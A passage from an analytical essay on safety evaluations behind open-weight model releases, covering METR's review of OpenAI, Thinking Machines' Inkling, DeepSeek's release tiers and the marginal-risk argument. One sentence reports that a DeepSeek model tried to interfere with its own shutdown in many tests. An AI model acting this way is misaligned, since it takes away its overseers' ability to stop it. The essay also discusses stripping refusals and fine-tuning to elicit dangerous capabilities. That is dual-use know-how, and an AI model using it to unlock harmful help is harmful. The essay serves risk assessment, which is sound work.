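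There were 17 recommendations, 6 of them highly urgent. METR counts them as follows:

| Subject | Adopted, of all recommendations | Adopted, of the highly urgent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

According to OpenAI's model card, the company adopted 9 recommendations. METR mentions that figure but does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have counted the remaining urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria, which METR considers only partly addressed.

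Two of the urgent changes concerned ProtocolQA, the biology test on which o3 had not yet beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which made the low final score more convincing. For the other urgent changes, OpenAI stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, reported results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed, and showed how extra computing power during one test affected the score.

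OpenAI adopted most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the advice on additional tests. The review therefore did more to support the claim that the training was good enough than the claim that the tests tracked real harm.

### The unpublished threshold

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High and the reasons for them. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the study came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

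Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. If OpenAI did this, its staff had some protection against talking themselves into a convenient answer. Outsiders have much less protection, because they can't check what OpenAI recorded or when.

OpenAI's two answers are compatible if the thresholds are only one part of the holistic process. But then OpenAI could decide not to classify a model as High even though it passed a threshold, or classify it as High even though it fell short. A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a test can turn out to be faulty, as the first version of ProtocolQA did. But a developer under commercial pressure can also use the flexibility to explain away an unwelcome score.

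METR would prefer that developers publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Because new tests make this difficult, it suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluation.

OpenAI has since become somewhat more open. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra gives numerical thresholds for several biology tests next to the model's scores. But if a threshold is first published with the result, readers can't tell when the company chose it.

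### The release of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, released the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time, and accepts text, images and audio. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". FAR.AI ran the outside tests of dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities. None of the four organisations reported capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models.

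The company's fine-tuning study was much narrower than OpenAI's. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and then ran them on its tests for weapons and cyber capabilities, but it does not report training either model to be better at those tasks. In the magic tricks example, this approach would give the helpful-only score of 45, not the trained score of 55. The compliant versions offered no help beyond what comparable open-weight models already provided.

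Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls these versions "refusal-suppressed variants" and gives no scores for them. Its safety scores are for the released model. FORTRESS is a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Inkling scored 78.0% on the benchmark's adversarial part, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This large difference in default behaviour would disappear if somebody removed Inkling's refusals.

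The case for release rests mainly on what attackers could already download. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 scored well above Inkling on the card's general benchmarks, including 82.7% against 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM 5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. An attacker could therefore get a generally stronger model without having to remove refusals. Inkling could still add risk if it improved much more from task training than GLM 5.2 does, or if its ability to handle images and audio helped with some harmful task.

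Thinking Machines accepted that test scores alone were not enough, so it also considered whether its models would make a harmful capability easier to use. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, compared with 77.6% for the larger Inkling. A compressed version of Inkling-Small needs about 180 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single recent Nvidia chip, while the compressed Inkling needs 600 gigabytes. Comparing only the scores would show hardly any change between the two releases, even though many more people can run the second model.

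The company had no published threshold to compare its results with. It describes its approach as "not a complete release standard" and does not specify what evidence should justify each expansion of access. It plans to publish criteria for access and conditions for stopping.

Its proposal for staged release could help with the problem of the hundred groups. A developer can first offer a model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. During the fine-tuning stage, the developer can see how far outsiders raise the model's abilities and can still revoke their access. However, people who intend serious harm might wait for the weights, so a fine-tuning stage with no alarming results would be only limited reassurance.

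### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The company had removed it from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which described the contents from copies readers had saved. The outlet gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the policy will stay in this form.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns it to a tier. A model can therefore be in a low tier for manipulation and a high one for cyberattacks.

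| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | An analysis of the model against red lines, safeguards, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
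| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A red-line analysis with a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

Red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek does not want a release to reach. The company adapted them from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that an L3 model's weights must stay private unless there is documented evidence of a sufficient margin.

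### Testing without guardrails

No published account of DeepSeek's policy mentions a requirement to fine-tune a model before testing it. The closest requirement is a test without guardrails, which applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release openly. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that DeepSeek turns off the protections in its online service and tests the model again, to approximate what outsiders will have once they download the weights.

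Testing a model without its provider's guardrails is a useful check. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to interfere with its own shutdown in 40% of tests without the guardrails and in 12% with them. But switching off the service's filters does not remove any refusals trained into the model's weights. Unless DeepSeek also removes these, it is measuring the default behaviour of the downloaded model.

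Refusals could then put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose a developer using DeepSeek's tiers tests a model that scores 5 on a dangerous task because it refuses most questions, but would score 55 after training. The best open-weight rival refuses nothing and scores 40. The new model would be in L1 and need only routine assessment, although an attacker could make it the most capable open-weight model on that task. The problem may be smaller for DeepSeek itself. Its V4 Pro had the lowest adversarial score of the nine models in Thinking Machines' FORTRESS comparison, which suggests it refuses relatively little.

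The safety margin raises a similar difficulty. METR's safety margin is an amount added to a model's score, while DeepSeek's is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses. If DeepSeek doesn't train its models on the dangerous tasks, its margin has to cover everything such training could add, which its experts would have to estimate from other models.

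The policy has some internal checks. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the teams that evaluate models are independent of those that manage releases. But the committee's members come from the company's own departments, including its product team, with outside experts invited when necessary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will strictly keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

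观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have instead announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models, to make open release safer. A low score from such a model would be weak evidence that it is safe unless it had first been trained on the test's tasks, because an attacker might start by restoring the capabilities the developer removed.

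### The case for judging marginal risk

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare a new model with models people can already download. They reason that an attacker will use the best model available, so withholding a weaker one doesn't hinder the attacker but deprives everyone else of its benefits. DeepSeek's policy lists these benefits as faster research, outside scrutiny of models, local control of data, and defences that don't depend on one supplier. Thinking Machines adds that people who defend computer systems need capable models that they can adapt.

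A strict limit on absolute risk can also become pointless. If a rival has already published a model that exceeds the limit, a developer that keeps an equivalent model private gives up the benefits of release and does little to reduce what attackers can do.

Measuring marginal risk properly is difficult, however. A developer usually compares the best scores, and two models with the same score may succeed at different tasks. Suppose an existing model and a new one each solve 50 of 100 problems, and 40 of these are the same. The best score has not changed, but someone with both models can solve

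50 + 50 − 40 = 60

problems. The new release has added 10, provided that the person can tell which answers are right.

The comparison also uses earlier releases as the baseline, however careless they were. If one company publishes a model that readily helps with dangerous work, every later company can cite it to justify its own release. The case for releasing Inkling uses GLM-5.2 in a similar way. That case may be correct, but it gives no reason to think that the existing level of risk is acceptable.

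### Many small steps

The gpt-oss paper itself raises the further objection that many small releases can together reach a dangerous level. Limiting the size of each step would not prevent this.

Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that score at most 3 points above the best existing open-weight model. The best score starts at 50, and the level at which the model would become dangerous is 70. After n releases the best score can be as high as

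50 + 3n

so it can reach 68 with the sixth release and 71 with the seventh. Every developer has followed the rule.

Adding a fixed ceiling of 70 would stop the seventh release. The main argument for using absolute risk is that the danger depends on what people can do with the model, however small the last improvement was. But the ceiling works only if nearly everyone observes it and developers compare it with the score after task training. If they use the scores of models as released, attackers could train a model past 70 long before developers record a score that high.

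DeepSeek's policy partly accounts for gradual increases. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that each risk estimate must record the marginal and cumulative contribution of a release, along with its severity, likelihood and uncertainty. But the tiers are relative, so when a stronger open-weight model comes out, a model that would have been in L2 moves down to L1, where the policy no longer calls for a red-line analysis. If another company published a model beyond one of the red lines, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker one as routine. Its general rule against proceeding with a release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable would still apply.

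A developer could account for both kinds of risk by using the marginal comparison while every available model is well below the danger level, and requiring much stronger evidence as the best open-weight models approach that level.

### The distance between open and closed models

How soon open-weight models will approach that level depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Estimates vary with the test:

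- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average in Epoch AI's index of general capability.
- In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.
- Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a more recent figure for the same field.
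- In SaferAI's tests of cyber and biology skills, GLM-5.2 trailed two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months, according to The Next Web.

Public tests may make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, or the test's questions may get into the training data. A company that uses public tests to sort its models into tiers could therefore rate them closer to the best closed models than they are.

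The gap can also be used to express marginal risk as time. In Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points, or roughly 2 points a month. If a new release raises the best open-weight score by 2 points, that level of ability becomes available about a month earlier than it otherwise would have. The conversion is crude because it assumes that another developer would have published an equally good model anyway, and because general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous skills. Still, it shows that the stake in many release decisions is how much time defenders have to prepare.

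A month could matter a good deal for some cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

Such benchmark comparisons generally use models as their developers released them. Anyone can train an open-weight model further on a chosen task, but customers of a closed model usually can't, so for a determined attacker, open models may lag closed ones by less than estimated.

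In September 2026, OpenAI was applying its framework to GPT-6 Astra, which reached Critical in cybersecurity. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in that field, one of them would have similar abilities by March or April 2027. Its developer could not use OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss, because no comparable open-weight model would exist yet. But once that model was public, the next developer could use the argument to release an equally dangerous one.
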